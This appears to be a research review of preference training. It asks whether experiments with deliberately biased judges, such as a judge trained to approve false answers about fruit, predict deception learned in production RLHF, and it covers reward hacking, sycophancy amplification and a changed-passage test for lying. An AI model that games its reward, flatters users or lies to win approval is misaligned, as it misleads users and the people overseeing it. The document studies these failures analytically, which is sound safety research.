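# What planted-bias judge experiments reveal about deception learned in production preference training

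## Preference training, planted errors and the question of transfer

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that it produces more of the answers that a judge scores highly. The judge can be a person, a statistical model of what people like, or another language model following written instructions. Developers use these methods because many of the qualities they want in an answer (tact, clarity, a sensible length) have no exact formula, but a judge can still pick the better of two answers. Training pushes the model, called the *policy* in this role, toward whatever the judge scores highly, including bad answers that score well because of the judge's blind spots.

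Some researchers study deception learned in preference training by giving the judge a *planted bias*, an error that they build in and therefore know exactly. In the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained several language models against a judge they had taught to get questions about fruit wrong, and the models learned to say false things about fruit. Companies train commercial models against judges with *naturally occurring errors*, which nobody planted and nobody has fully listed. Ideally, the planted-bias experiments would predict whether a model trained against those judges learns to deceive in the same way, to the same degree, or at all.

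### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as the canonical recipe. It starts with a model that has learned to predict web text and has then been trained on roughly ten thousand worked examples of answering questions. This model, called the policy, generates two or more answers to each of many prompts, and a rater marks which one is better.

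The developer then fits a *reward model* to those comparisons. This is usually a copy of the same language model, altered to output a single number $r$ for any prompt and answer. The common way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

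When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until these predicted chances match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

Optimization comes last. The policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this stage.) Without any restraint the policy can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so the developer usually subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi$, training then maximizes

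$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model, even when moving further would increase the reward.

Raters make mistakes when comparing answers, and the reward model adds its own when it extrapolates from those comparisons to answers no rater saw. Optimization then favors high scores, including those that result from these mistakes. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, and the *reference reward* is a more trusted score that shows whether the answers really improved. *Reward hacking* occurs when the policy raises the proxy by exploiting the judge's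 errors while the reference stalls or falls. The drift penalty limits how far this can go, but it measures only distance, so it penalizes a move toward a false answer no more than an equally large move toward a true one.

### Who does the judging in 2026

A *production pipeline*, the full sequence of data, judges and training stages behind a released model, now has many more parts than this. Developers increasingly use programs to check answers where possible, by running the code or comparing a number. For other answers, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two main forms of supervision are rubrics, which are written criteria that a judge applies to a single answer, and preferences between answers.

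Human raters still contribute to preference training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In some pipelines, their share of the work has become small. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of models, says that its developers dropped the conventional reward model, which needs a lot of human annotation, and kept only a minimal set of human judgments.

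Some developers also train their models on reactions from end users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", which about one message in a thousand does. Meta used it alongside two other reward models trained on the judgments of paid annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the coding company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and ships a new version of its model as often as every five hours. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that conversations in ChatGPT and Codex may go into training, but does not specify whether any of them serve as a reward.

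The remaining judges are automatic and fail in different ways. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes combining three kinds for general conversation. Fixed rules are precise but cover little. Reward models that output only a number give steady scores and take little compute, but the developers found them more open to reward hacking than language models that write out an evaluation. The language models' scores are noisier. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the AI judge and the policy are the same network, and training improves its judging and answering together.

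Two other changes affect what a judge's error can do. First, the drift penalty is no longer universal. Meta's pipeline has one, but GLM-5's developers removed it from their reasoning stage to speed up learning. Second, the model that people use may never have been trained directly against the judge. DeepSeek trains specialists, then trains a single student to imitate the output probabilities of more than ten of them, a step known as distillation. An exploit learned by one specialist reaches users only if the student learns it too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps this general recipe and puts nearly all the effort into automated pipelines that generate tasks with their reference solutions and reward signals. A fault in the generator can therefore cause a fault in the reward even if no rater is involved.

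### Why plant an error

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why watching one of these pipelines tends to be a disappointing way to study reward hacking. The true quality of an answer is usually unobservable, so a rising score may mean better answers or better exploitation. A real judge has many entangled biases, so it is hard to trace a behavior to any one of them. And nobody knows when the exploitation began.

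Meta's training on users' heart emoji shows all three difficulties. In a live test, the policy trained hardest on predicted hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone became bubblier and its helpfulness score dropped, and Han and colleagues warn that pushing too hard for hearts produces repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The helpfulness score can't show whether users were better off, because another reward model produced it. The heart signal also mixes users' taste for warmth with their habit of leaving hearts at the end of a chat and their dislike of being refused. Finally, comparing finished models doesn't show when pleasing people turned into gaming them.

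Planting an error removes most of this. Wang and colleagues treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bundle of biases and noise. They then build a judge in which one bias is under their control:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the score from an ordinary AI judge, $b$ is 1 if the answer contains some chosen feature, such as praise of itself, and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Since the experimenters record the two parts separately, they can identify the training step at which the proxy diverges from the reference. "Unbiased" means only that nobody has added the bonus. The ordinary judge is still a language model with naturally occurring errors, and a policy can exploit those errors unnoticed.

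### Falsehood, lie and deception

A policy that praises itself to win points is hacking its reward but not necessarily deceiving anyone, and a policy can say false things without lying. A *falsehood* is a false statement, and a *lie* is a falsehood that the speaker does not believe. Hofstätter and colleagues use Ward and co-authors' definition of *deception*, in which one agent intentionally causes another to believe something false that the first agent does not believe.

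Suppose a policy is given a passage stating that apples are low in potassium, and a user asks it whether apples are high in potassium. If the policy answers "yes", the answer is a falsehood, even if the policy simply misread the passage. The answer is a lie if the policy understood the passage and does not believe its own answer. The lie is also deception if the policy told it to make the user believe it, and the user does. A policy can also deceive without saying anything false, by carefully selecting which truths to tell.

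It is hard to establish what a language model believes, so Hofstätter and colleagues use a behavioral test. They reverse what the passage says and check whether the answer reverses too. A policy that contradicts both versions must be using the passage, and they count it as lying. The test rules out misreading, but it is weaker evidence of belief in any richer sense, because a policy that had only learned to invert whatever it reads about fruit would also pass.

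Intent is harder still. The authors argue that models trained to be rated truthful intend to be rated truthful, which would make their lies intentional. They call the argument informal, and for that reason make lying their main claim. The caution seems right: aiming at a high rating is one thing and aiming at a false belief in somebody's head is another, and training could produce the first without the second. (Whether the experimenters themselves set out to produce misleading behavior, or it emerged unasked, is a different distinction, and it matters in the work with human raters.)

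### Three kinds of validity, and what might carry over

These doubts concern three kinds of validity that social scientists distinguish. *Internal validity* is about whether the planted error produced the behavior or the same training would have produced it anyway. *Construct validity* is about whether the thing measured is really deception, or only falsehood or flattery. *External validity* is about whether the finding holds in another setting, here a production pipeline.

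Planted experiments are strongest at establishing cause. Wang and colleagues compare each biased run with one that has no bonus but is otherwise set up the same way. Experiments without a planted error can also establish cause. Meta trained three policies that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts and assigned users to them at random, which is good evidence that the heart reward caused the change. However, the reward had several faults, and that design can't show which of them was responsible. Planting doesn't help with construct validity, because knowing exactly where the judge is wrong doesn't reveal what the policy believes or intends.

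Results from planted errors may not fully transfer to production training. Experiments typically plant a single, consistent error and keep it fixed for the whole run. When a judge trains along with the policy, as DeepSeek's does, its errors can change during the run. Developers also change rewards midway and use one judge to counteract another. Han and colleagues noticed that their heart model scored proper refusals too low, found that filtering the data barely helped, and left the error in place, relying on the safety reward to offset it. An error offset in this way may have much less effect than the same error alone, or may show up only on prompts where nothing offsets it.

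A planted result has at least six parts, and some could transfer while others do not, so it makes little sense to ask whether the result transfers as a whole.

1. That the behavior occurs. Even a planted bonus does not guarantee this. Wang and colleagues tried eight combinations of task and bias, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of them.
2. Its direction, meaning which way the answers change. Here a known error yields a prediction, and not only in the laboratory: Meta's users often left hearts when closing a conversation warmly, and the over-trained policy wrote warm farewells.
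3. Its size. On a health benchmark, Wang and colleagues' policy scored 47.4 after training without a bonus, 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, and 36.1 with an equally large bonus for self-praise. The experimenters also choose how large the bonus is, so part of any effect size is their own decision.
4. Its timing. On an instruction-following task the policy began exploiting the word bonus around step 116 and the self-praise bonus around step 478. Features that already tended to accompany good answers came first. That ordering has some chance of holding elsewhere; the step counts have very little.
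5. Whom or what it targets. A policy might say false things only where the judge errs, or on every subject, or only to the users who reward it. Hofstätter and colleagues found that larger models confined their falsehoods more closely to the judge's weak spot.
6. Which remedies work. Putting two correctly answered questions on unrelated subjects into the prompt made the fruit-trained models more truthful, and whoever does that needs no knowledge of the error. Correcting the judge's fruit labels is the more obvious cure, but it is open only to someone who already knows that the judge is wrong about fruit.

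## Theory: when an evaluator's error changes a model's behavior

A judge's error about an answer does not always make that answer more common after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when the error does change the policy. The paper studies sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but its theorems about optimization apply to any feature of an answer that can be labeled, including falsehood. The theorems are most useful for determining the direction and size of an effect.

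### Reweighting the starting policy

Shapira and colleagues use the standard training objective, but they weight the drift penalty by 1/β instead of the usual β. A larger β in their notation therefore means more optimization pressure, and β = 5 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.2. The rest of this section uses their notation, except where it refers to a penalty weight.

Suppose that training could set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately, and that it ran until no improvement was left. The best policy would then be

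$$\pi^*_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting policy and $Z_x(\beta)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. To see why nothing does better, one can rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$ as a constant minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*_\beta$. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same.

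Now let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer is false and 0 if it is true. The change in the rate of falsehood on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Training increases the share of false answers exactly when falsehood has a positive covariance with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among answers that the starting policy already gives. This happens when false answers have a higher average weight than true ones. If a judge overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, even a large one, the error does not change the model's behavior.

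Because $g$ is a yes/no label, the result simplifies. Write $p$ for the starting rate of falsehood, $m_1$ for the average weight of the false answers and $m_0$ for the average weight of the true ones. The new rate is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of a false answer by $m_1/m_0$. False answers become more common if $m_1 > m_0$ and less common if $m_1 < m_0$.

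When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the *mean gap*. The mean gap is the average reward of false answers minus the average reward of true ones. Anyone with access to the judge can estimate it by scoring a sample of false answers and a sample of true ones, without training anything.

### A worked example

Suppose every false answer gets one fixed reward, every true answer gets another, and β = 5. The odds multiplier is then $e^{5 \times \text{gap}}$, where the gap is the difference between the two rewards.

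| Falsehood rate before | Reward gap | Odds multiplier | Falsehood rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 148 | 94.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 148 | 12.9% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.65 | 15.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.16% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 corresponds to raters who prefer the false answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.1 to raters who prefer it 52.5% of the time. Every row shows an increase, but its size ranges from 84 percentage points to less than a tenth of a percentage point. An experimenter who wants a visible effect from an affordable run has good reason to choose conditions like those in the first row. If a production judge's conditions are closer to those in another row, the experiment will correctly predict the direction of the effect but be far off on its size.

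Scaling the planted effect down in proportion doesn't fix this. The small-β approximation is tolerable in the third row, where it gives a rise of 4.5 points and the true rise is 5.5. In the second row, it gives half a point and the true rise is 12.8. At β = 5 and a gap of 1, a policy that starts out truthful 99.9% of the time ends up giving a false answer one time in eight. Shapira and colleagues' remark that a starting policy confident in its own knowledge has almost nothing to amplify is therefore right under weak pressure, but not at this strength.

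The odds multiplier is steadier than the percentage-point change because it doesn't depend on the starting rate. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, discuss a blood-pressure treatment that cut the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its former level in both mild and moderate cases, but prevented 80 strokes per 1,000 moderate cases and only 6 per 1,000 mild ones. They find that absolute differences are easier to generalize in most settings. Here, though, the exponential form of the optimum makes odds the natural measure, at least for one prompt at a time.

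The same algebra applies to the bonuses that Wang and colleagues added to an AI judge. Adding $\alpha$ to the reward of every answer with some feature multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{\beta\alpha}$, relative to the same training without the bonus, whatever else the judge rewards. Equal bonuses should therefore multiply the odds equally, but features that start at different frequencies should still end at different frequencies. Their policy exploited the bonus in only six of eight combinations. On this theory, in the other two, either the feature started so rare that a large multiplier still left it rare, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

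### Selecting the best of N

Best-of-N changes the answers without training the policy. One draws N answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $U_x(y)$ be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left(g,\, U_x^{\,N-1}\right)$$

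This result has the same form as the one for training, with rank in place of reward. It describes the selection exactly, while the training formula describes an optimum that a real run only approaches.

Best-of-N selection uses only the ranks of the scores. If every false answer outscores every true one, best-of-16 raises a 10% falsehood rate to 81% and a 0.1% rate to 1.6%, whether the gap in scores is 1 or 0.1. The real scores of true and false answers overlap, so the size of the gap relative to their spread still matters. But once a planted bonus puts every false answer on top, doubling it won't change the results of best-of-N, though it could greatly change the results of training.

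### From a rater's choices to a reward gap

In a planted experiment the experimenters create the reward gap. In ordinary preference training it comes from the raters, by way of the reward model. Shapira and colleagues point out that only comparisons between a false answer and a true one can separate the average rewards of the two groups. For each such pair they take the probability $P$ that raters prefer the false answer, convert it to log-odds, and average:

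$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{false beats true})}{1 - P(\text{false beats true})}\right]$$

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and data is unlimited, the mean gap in the learned reward equals $B(x)$ exactly. Raters who choose the false answer in 60% of these pairs create a gap of about 0.41. At β = 5, this fairly mild preference raises the falsehood rate from 10% to 46%.

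Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a positive gap, however. Suppose nine tenths of the false answers beat the true ones 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so blatant that they win only 1% of the time. False answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower because the blatant ones score so far below the true answers. Very weak optimization would then reduce falsehood slightly. But at β = 5, the same judge raises the rate of false answers from 10% to 43%, because the exponential weight nearly eliminates the blatant falsehoods and promotes the plausible ones.

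The reward model can also distort what raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' bias is +0.316 and the fitted reward has a gap of −0.066, because no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the raters' choices. They also prove a bound on the damage. If all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions on these pairs are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the gap is at least

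$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta$ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the bound guarantees a positive gap only when $B(x)$ exceeds 0.22, roughly a 55% preference for the false answer. A planted bias can easily exceed this threshold, but a slight natural one may not. Audits are needed to measure how strongly real raters prefer false answers.

It is less certain why raters would lean this way. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some favor an answer because it is supportive, and others because they share the user's misconception. If the second cause matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They don't test this conjecture, but the pipelines at Meta and Cursor meet that condition because they learn from users' own reactions. Averaging over more judges of the same kind would not help much,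 since an error they all share leaves the gap in place.

### Tests on public reward models

In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues put the bias in the user's message and leave the judge unchanged, so their name for the method, "bias injection", is misleading here. One version adds a mistaken guess to a factual question ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). The other challenges the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). The judges are three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so any errors in them arose naturally.

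For each prompt, the experimenters generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's stance in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They compared the two groups' average scores. On most prompts the accuracy-first answers scored higher, but on roughly 30–40% the agreeing answers did, slightly more often when the user had challenged an earlier answer than when the user had suggested one. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was similar across source datasets and across the three reward models, regardless of model size.

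These percentages are less reliable than they look. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers along with their content, and a reward model that scores an encouraging tone highly would then appear to reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. In one of the prompts they show, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, so agreeing would not mean endorsing a false claim.

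Next they tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by the sign of the measured gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, based on Llama 3. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Part of this result is nearly automatic, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. It is still informative that a gap measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another's, without any planted error. They also found that the Llama model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. That fits the theory, but comparing two finished models can't show that the reward gap caused the difference.

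The theory also gives a remedy, which the paper does not test in training. On prompts where the user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(m_1/m_0)$, which equals the gap in the worked example. Applying it requires detecting agreement reliably and knowing when the user is wrong. A noisy detector would act as another judge whose errors the policy could exploit.

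### Carrying an effect to a new setting

If the size of an effect depends on known factors, it may be possible to adjust for them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define *transportability* as a license to apply a causal effect from an experiment to a population where nobody has run the experiment. They complain that researchers tend to list threats to generalization but seldom state the assumptions that would permit it.

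In their example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, one can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and average using New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $do(x)$ means that the experimenters imposed treatment $x$, $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is age, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula requires age-specific results from the trial and the target city's age distribution. It also assumes that age is the only relevant difference between the cities, and this assumption has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works.

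In the worked example, the effect of a planted error depends on the starting rate of the behavior, the reward gap and the optimization pressure. Prompts take the place of residents. The starting rate and the reward gap vary from prompt to prompt, so one can group prompts by these two factors and reweight the groups. Optimization pressure is a property of the whole run, so it has to match across the runs being compared, or one needs a formula for how the effect changes with it.

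Suppose a laboratory plants a gap of 1 on prompts where the policy gives false answers 10% of the time before training, and finds that it does so 94% of the time afterwards. In production, 1% of prompts have that 10% starting rate and the rest have a rate of 0.1%. With the same gap and pressure, reweighting predicts that the overall rate of false answers will rise from 0.2% to about 14%. If the production gap is 0.1, the predicted rise is from 0.2% to 0.3%. One has to calculate the effect for each group of prompts before averaging, because in the 14% case the odds of a false answer grow 148-fold on each prompt, while the odds of the overall rate grow only 80-fold.

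The laboratory in this example could not have made either prediction from its own data, because it never tested a starting rate of 0.1%. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) recommends that experimenters report the range they tested for each modifying factor, since the result applies only within that range. For planted-bias experiments, that would mean varying the size of the error and the starting rate, down to the small values that production systems may well have.

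Measurement in the target is the harder requirement. A developer can sample its own starting policy and knows its training settings, but to estimate the reward gap it must also know which answers are false, on subjects where it may have no better judge than the one it is using. A stand-in such as a truthfulness benchmark can mislead. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which language proficiency stands in for age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, people with equal proficiency in the two cities differ in age and may respond differently to the treatment. Similarly, two models with the same benchmark score could have very different falsehood rates on the prompts that matter. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) add in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that their results extend to large ones, so someone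 has to check at the larger scale.

Predicting only the direction of an effect at an unmeasured site, which *AExGym* (2024) calls *sign generalization*, requires weaker assumptions than predicting its size. On a single prompt, false answers need only have a higher average weight than true ones at both the measured and unmeasured sites.

### Where real training departs from the theory

The optimum described so far assumes that training adjusts each prompt separately. A real policy uses one set of parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one affects the others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this effect in a network small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. They trained it on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer for each. Since both earned the same reward, the planted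 answers' share of accepted answers would stay at its starting value of about 13% at the optimum.

When the evaluator accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, the share of accepted wrong answers fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and that average is not clearly different from no change. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while wrong answers accepted on a single problem still became rarer. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error no longer affected the result. Li and colleagues explain that, because the problems share parameters, rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on all of them, and accepting it makes it more likely.

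This means one would also have to measure the breadth of the error. It also undermines simple reweighting, because the effect on one prompt depends on the other prompts in the training set. A planted error about a single subject is narrow by design, whereas a bias toward agreement could affect almost any conversation. If the mechanism works the same way in large models, which nobody has tested, narrow planted errors would understate the effects of broad natural ones.

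A strong drift penalty made the network match the theory again. With a penalty weight of 0.3 in the usual convention, the suppression of narrow errors disappeared, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. The formula is therefore least reliable for pipelines without the penalty, such as GLM-5's reasoning stage. Without the penalty, β is infinite and the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers, but the actual result depends on the path training takes and when it stops.

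Reweighting also cannot produce an answer that has zero probability under the starting policy, at any β. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice the problem is that training may never sample the answer. With a gap of 1 and β = 15, the optimum raises a behavior from one answer in a million to 77%, but a run that samples 100,000 answers at the starting rate has only about a 10% chance of sampling it at least once. Conversely, real training can build up a strategy in small steps, each of them rewarded, and the formula doesn't describe how or when that happens.

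Rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect as pressure increases. Suppose that true answers all earn 1, that 99% of false answers earn 0, and that the remaining 1% earn 3. This judge gives true answers a much higher reward on average. From a starting rate of 10%, falsehood drops to 4.6% at β = 1 but rises to 96% at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible with an example in which the rare high scores belong to the other group. An audit could easily miss these rare answers, because a sample of 64 false answers, the number they scored per prompt, has about an even chance of containing none of them.

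How often this happens depends on the upper tail of the judge's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies can earn unlimited reward while staying close to the starting policy and being no more useful. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they expect that future sources of reward could be worse. A planted bonus of fixed size has no tail, so an experiment that uses one can't reveal this kind of reversal.

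Finally, the label $g$ marks a property of the text, so the theorem predicts how often a policy will give a false answer, but not whether the policy is lying or means to deceive.

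## Planted factual errors: the fruit-question experiment

Hofstätter and colleagues designed their fruit experiment to test whether a policy produces false statements despite having the truth available, which only an experiment can show. They ran it in a research training programme under Francis Rhys Ward and published it online as *Tall Tales at Different Scales*.

### A judge that is wrong about fruit

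In the reading comprehension task, the policy receives a question and a short passage containing the answer. Most of the questions came from MultiRC, an existing dataset that labels each candidate answer true or false. GPT-4 wrote the fruit questions in the same format, along with true answers and deliberately false ones. Fruit was chosen because most of what models learn about it from the web is accurate, and there are no popular conspiracy theories about it. MultiRC also has almost no fruit questions, which kept the planted error separate from the other questions.

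The experiment used two judges, both trained from Llama-2-7B. The clean judge learned from the correct labels. The biased judge learned from the same labels, except that those on the generated fruit questions were flipped so that it would approve false answers about fruit, reject true ones, and judge other subjects normally. The biased judge supplied the training signal, with the clean judge as the reference.

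The policies ranged from small open models in the GPT-Neo family, through Llama-2-7B, to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Fruit questions made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of roughly 2,600 training examples. The test set had about 2,800 questions, half of them about fruit. If the judges made no mistakes apart from the planted one, three simple policies would score like this:

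| Policy | Answers the clean judge approves | Answers the biased judge approves |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful about everything | 100% | 50% |
| False about fruit only | 50% | 100% |
| False about everything | 0% | 50% |

Training against the biased judge should push a policy toward the middle row, as long as the training data includes subjects besides fruit. A policy trained only on fruit questions never loses reward for errors on other subjects.

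### What the policies learned

The biased judge's approval tended to peak when fruit made up 50% or 75% of the training data, and it dropped at 100%. Targeting, measured as the rate of false answers on fruit minus the rate on other subjects, was stronger in larger models, which also needed less fruit data to reach it. GPT-Neo-2.7B won much more approval from the biased judge with 75% fruit than with 25%, while GPT-3.5 scored about the same at 25, 50 and 75%. Even at 25%, the training data included about 670 fruit questions, many of them near-duplicates.

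Policies trained only on fruit questions (the 100% condition) became untruthful in general. The clean judge approved only 14.83% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 13.32% of GPT-3.5's. Because half of the test questions were not about fruit, neither model could have answered more than about 30% of those truthfully. The paper concludes that lying generalizes. The 100% condition is also the one least like production training, where prompts cover thousands of other subjects and a policy would be penalized for being wrong about everything.

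The two-shot remedy adds two correctly answered questions to the prompt, one about a bank's acquisitions and one about a hooded figure in a story. In models trained on fruit alone, it raised truthfulness from 14.83% to 47.65% for Llama-2-7B and from 13.32% to 26.55% for GPT-3.5. The odds of a truthful answer rose by a factor of about 5.2 for Llama and 2.4 for GPT-3.5. The authors report that answers about fruit improved too, but these totals don't show by how much. Llama's gain of 33 percentage points could in principle have come entirely from the other half of the test. The remedy leaves the trained policy unchanged, so it works only while the examples are in the prompt.

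The policies also had to answer yes or no to the follow-up question "Are you sure?" GPT-3.5 without any fruit training stood by true answers and withdrew false ones. After training on fruit alone, it did the reverse on every subject, and after training on a mixture of data, it did so more selectively. The smaller models replied more or less at random. A policy that had simply learned to give wrong answers would behave the same way as the fruit-trained GPT-3.5, because the wrong reply is yes when the original answer was false and no when it was true. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that GPT-3.5 was trying to keep up a deception, even though nobody had trained it to defend its answers.

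### Receiving falsehoods and finding them

The experiment used two training methods, which support different conclusions. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns to reproduce the answers in the dataset that the biased judge accepts. For fruit questions, these are mostly false answers that GPT-4 had already written, so the policy doesn't have to discover that the judge rewards false answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy is given only the passage and the question and writes its own answer. Its reward is the probability, according to the biased judge, that the answer is true, so the policy must produce false answers itself before training can reinforce them.

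It is only partly clear which method trained each policy. The reinforcement learning ran on models with openly available weights, and the paper names GPT-Neo-2.7B as one of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo almost certainly learned by imitation, because OpenAI has never released its weights. Llama-2-7B could have been trained either way, and the paper gives its two-shot figures without saying which method produced them.

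This weakens the finding about model size. GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-3.5 differ in developer, pretraining data and probably training method as well as size. In theory, the trend might also fail to hold under reinforcement learning, because the judge can reward only the false answers that a model gives. A small model often misreads a passage and so gives many, but a stronger model that has just read that apples are round will rarely say anything else. Larger models might therefore learn faster from false examples but slower from a biased reward.

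The reinforcement learning also put the policy under strong pressure. The weight on the drift penalty started at 0.05, which is β = 20 in the notation of Shapira and colleagues. Since the reward is a probability, a judge that is fully confident in its mistake creates a reward gap of 1, and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a false answer by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. (The software adjusts the weight during the run to hold the drift near a target, so this describes only the starting setting.) Under that much pressure, almost any policy that sometimes answers falsely should end up doing so nearly always. The size of the effect is therefore very little evidence of what a judge with a slight or occasional bias would do.

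Later work at OpenAI shows that reinforcement learning can also teach a stronger model to give false answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini against an AI grader instructed to reward inaccurate answers, with separate runs for health, legal and car-maintenance advice and for computer code. The policy eventually reached the maximum reward in every case except health. After this training, a version of o3-mini without safety training gave more malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions than the ordinary version did. When they trained GPT-4o by imitation instead, prior safety training made no meaningful difference. They suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more when a policy learns from its own answers, and the reweighting formula implies the same. However, their grader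 rewarded falsehood throughout each dataset, so the experiment corresponds to training only on fruit questions and doesn't test a judge with a blind spot.

### The changed-passage test

To show that a policy is lying, we need evidence of what it takes to be true. One way to get this is to ask it neutrally. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later test of honesty, compares what a model states under pressure with what it answers when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. This doesn't work on a policy trained to answer fruit questions falsely, because the policy also gives false answers to neutral questions about fruit.

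Hofstätter and colleagues changed the passage instead. Suppose one version states that apples are round and the other that they are square, and the question is what shape apples are. There are four possible results:

| Answer when the passage says "round" | Answer when the passage says "square" | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Round | Square | Honest |
| Square | Round | Lying |
| Round | Round | Impossible to classify |
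| Square | Square | Impossible to classify |

When a policy's answer changes with the passage, the authors call what the passage states the policy's *accepted belief*.

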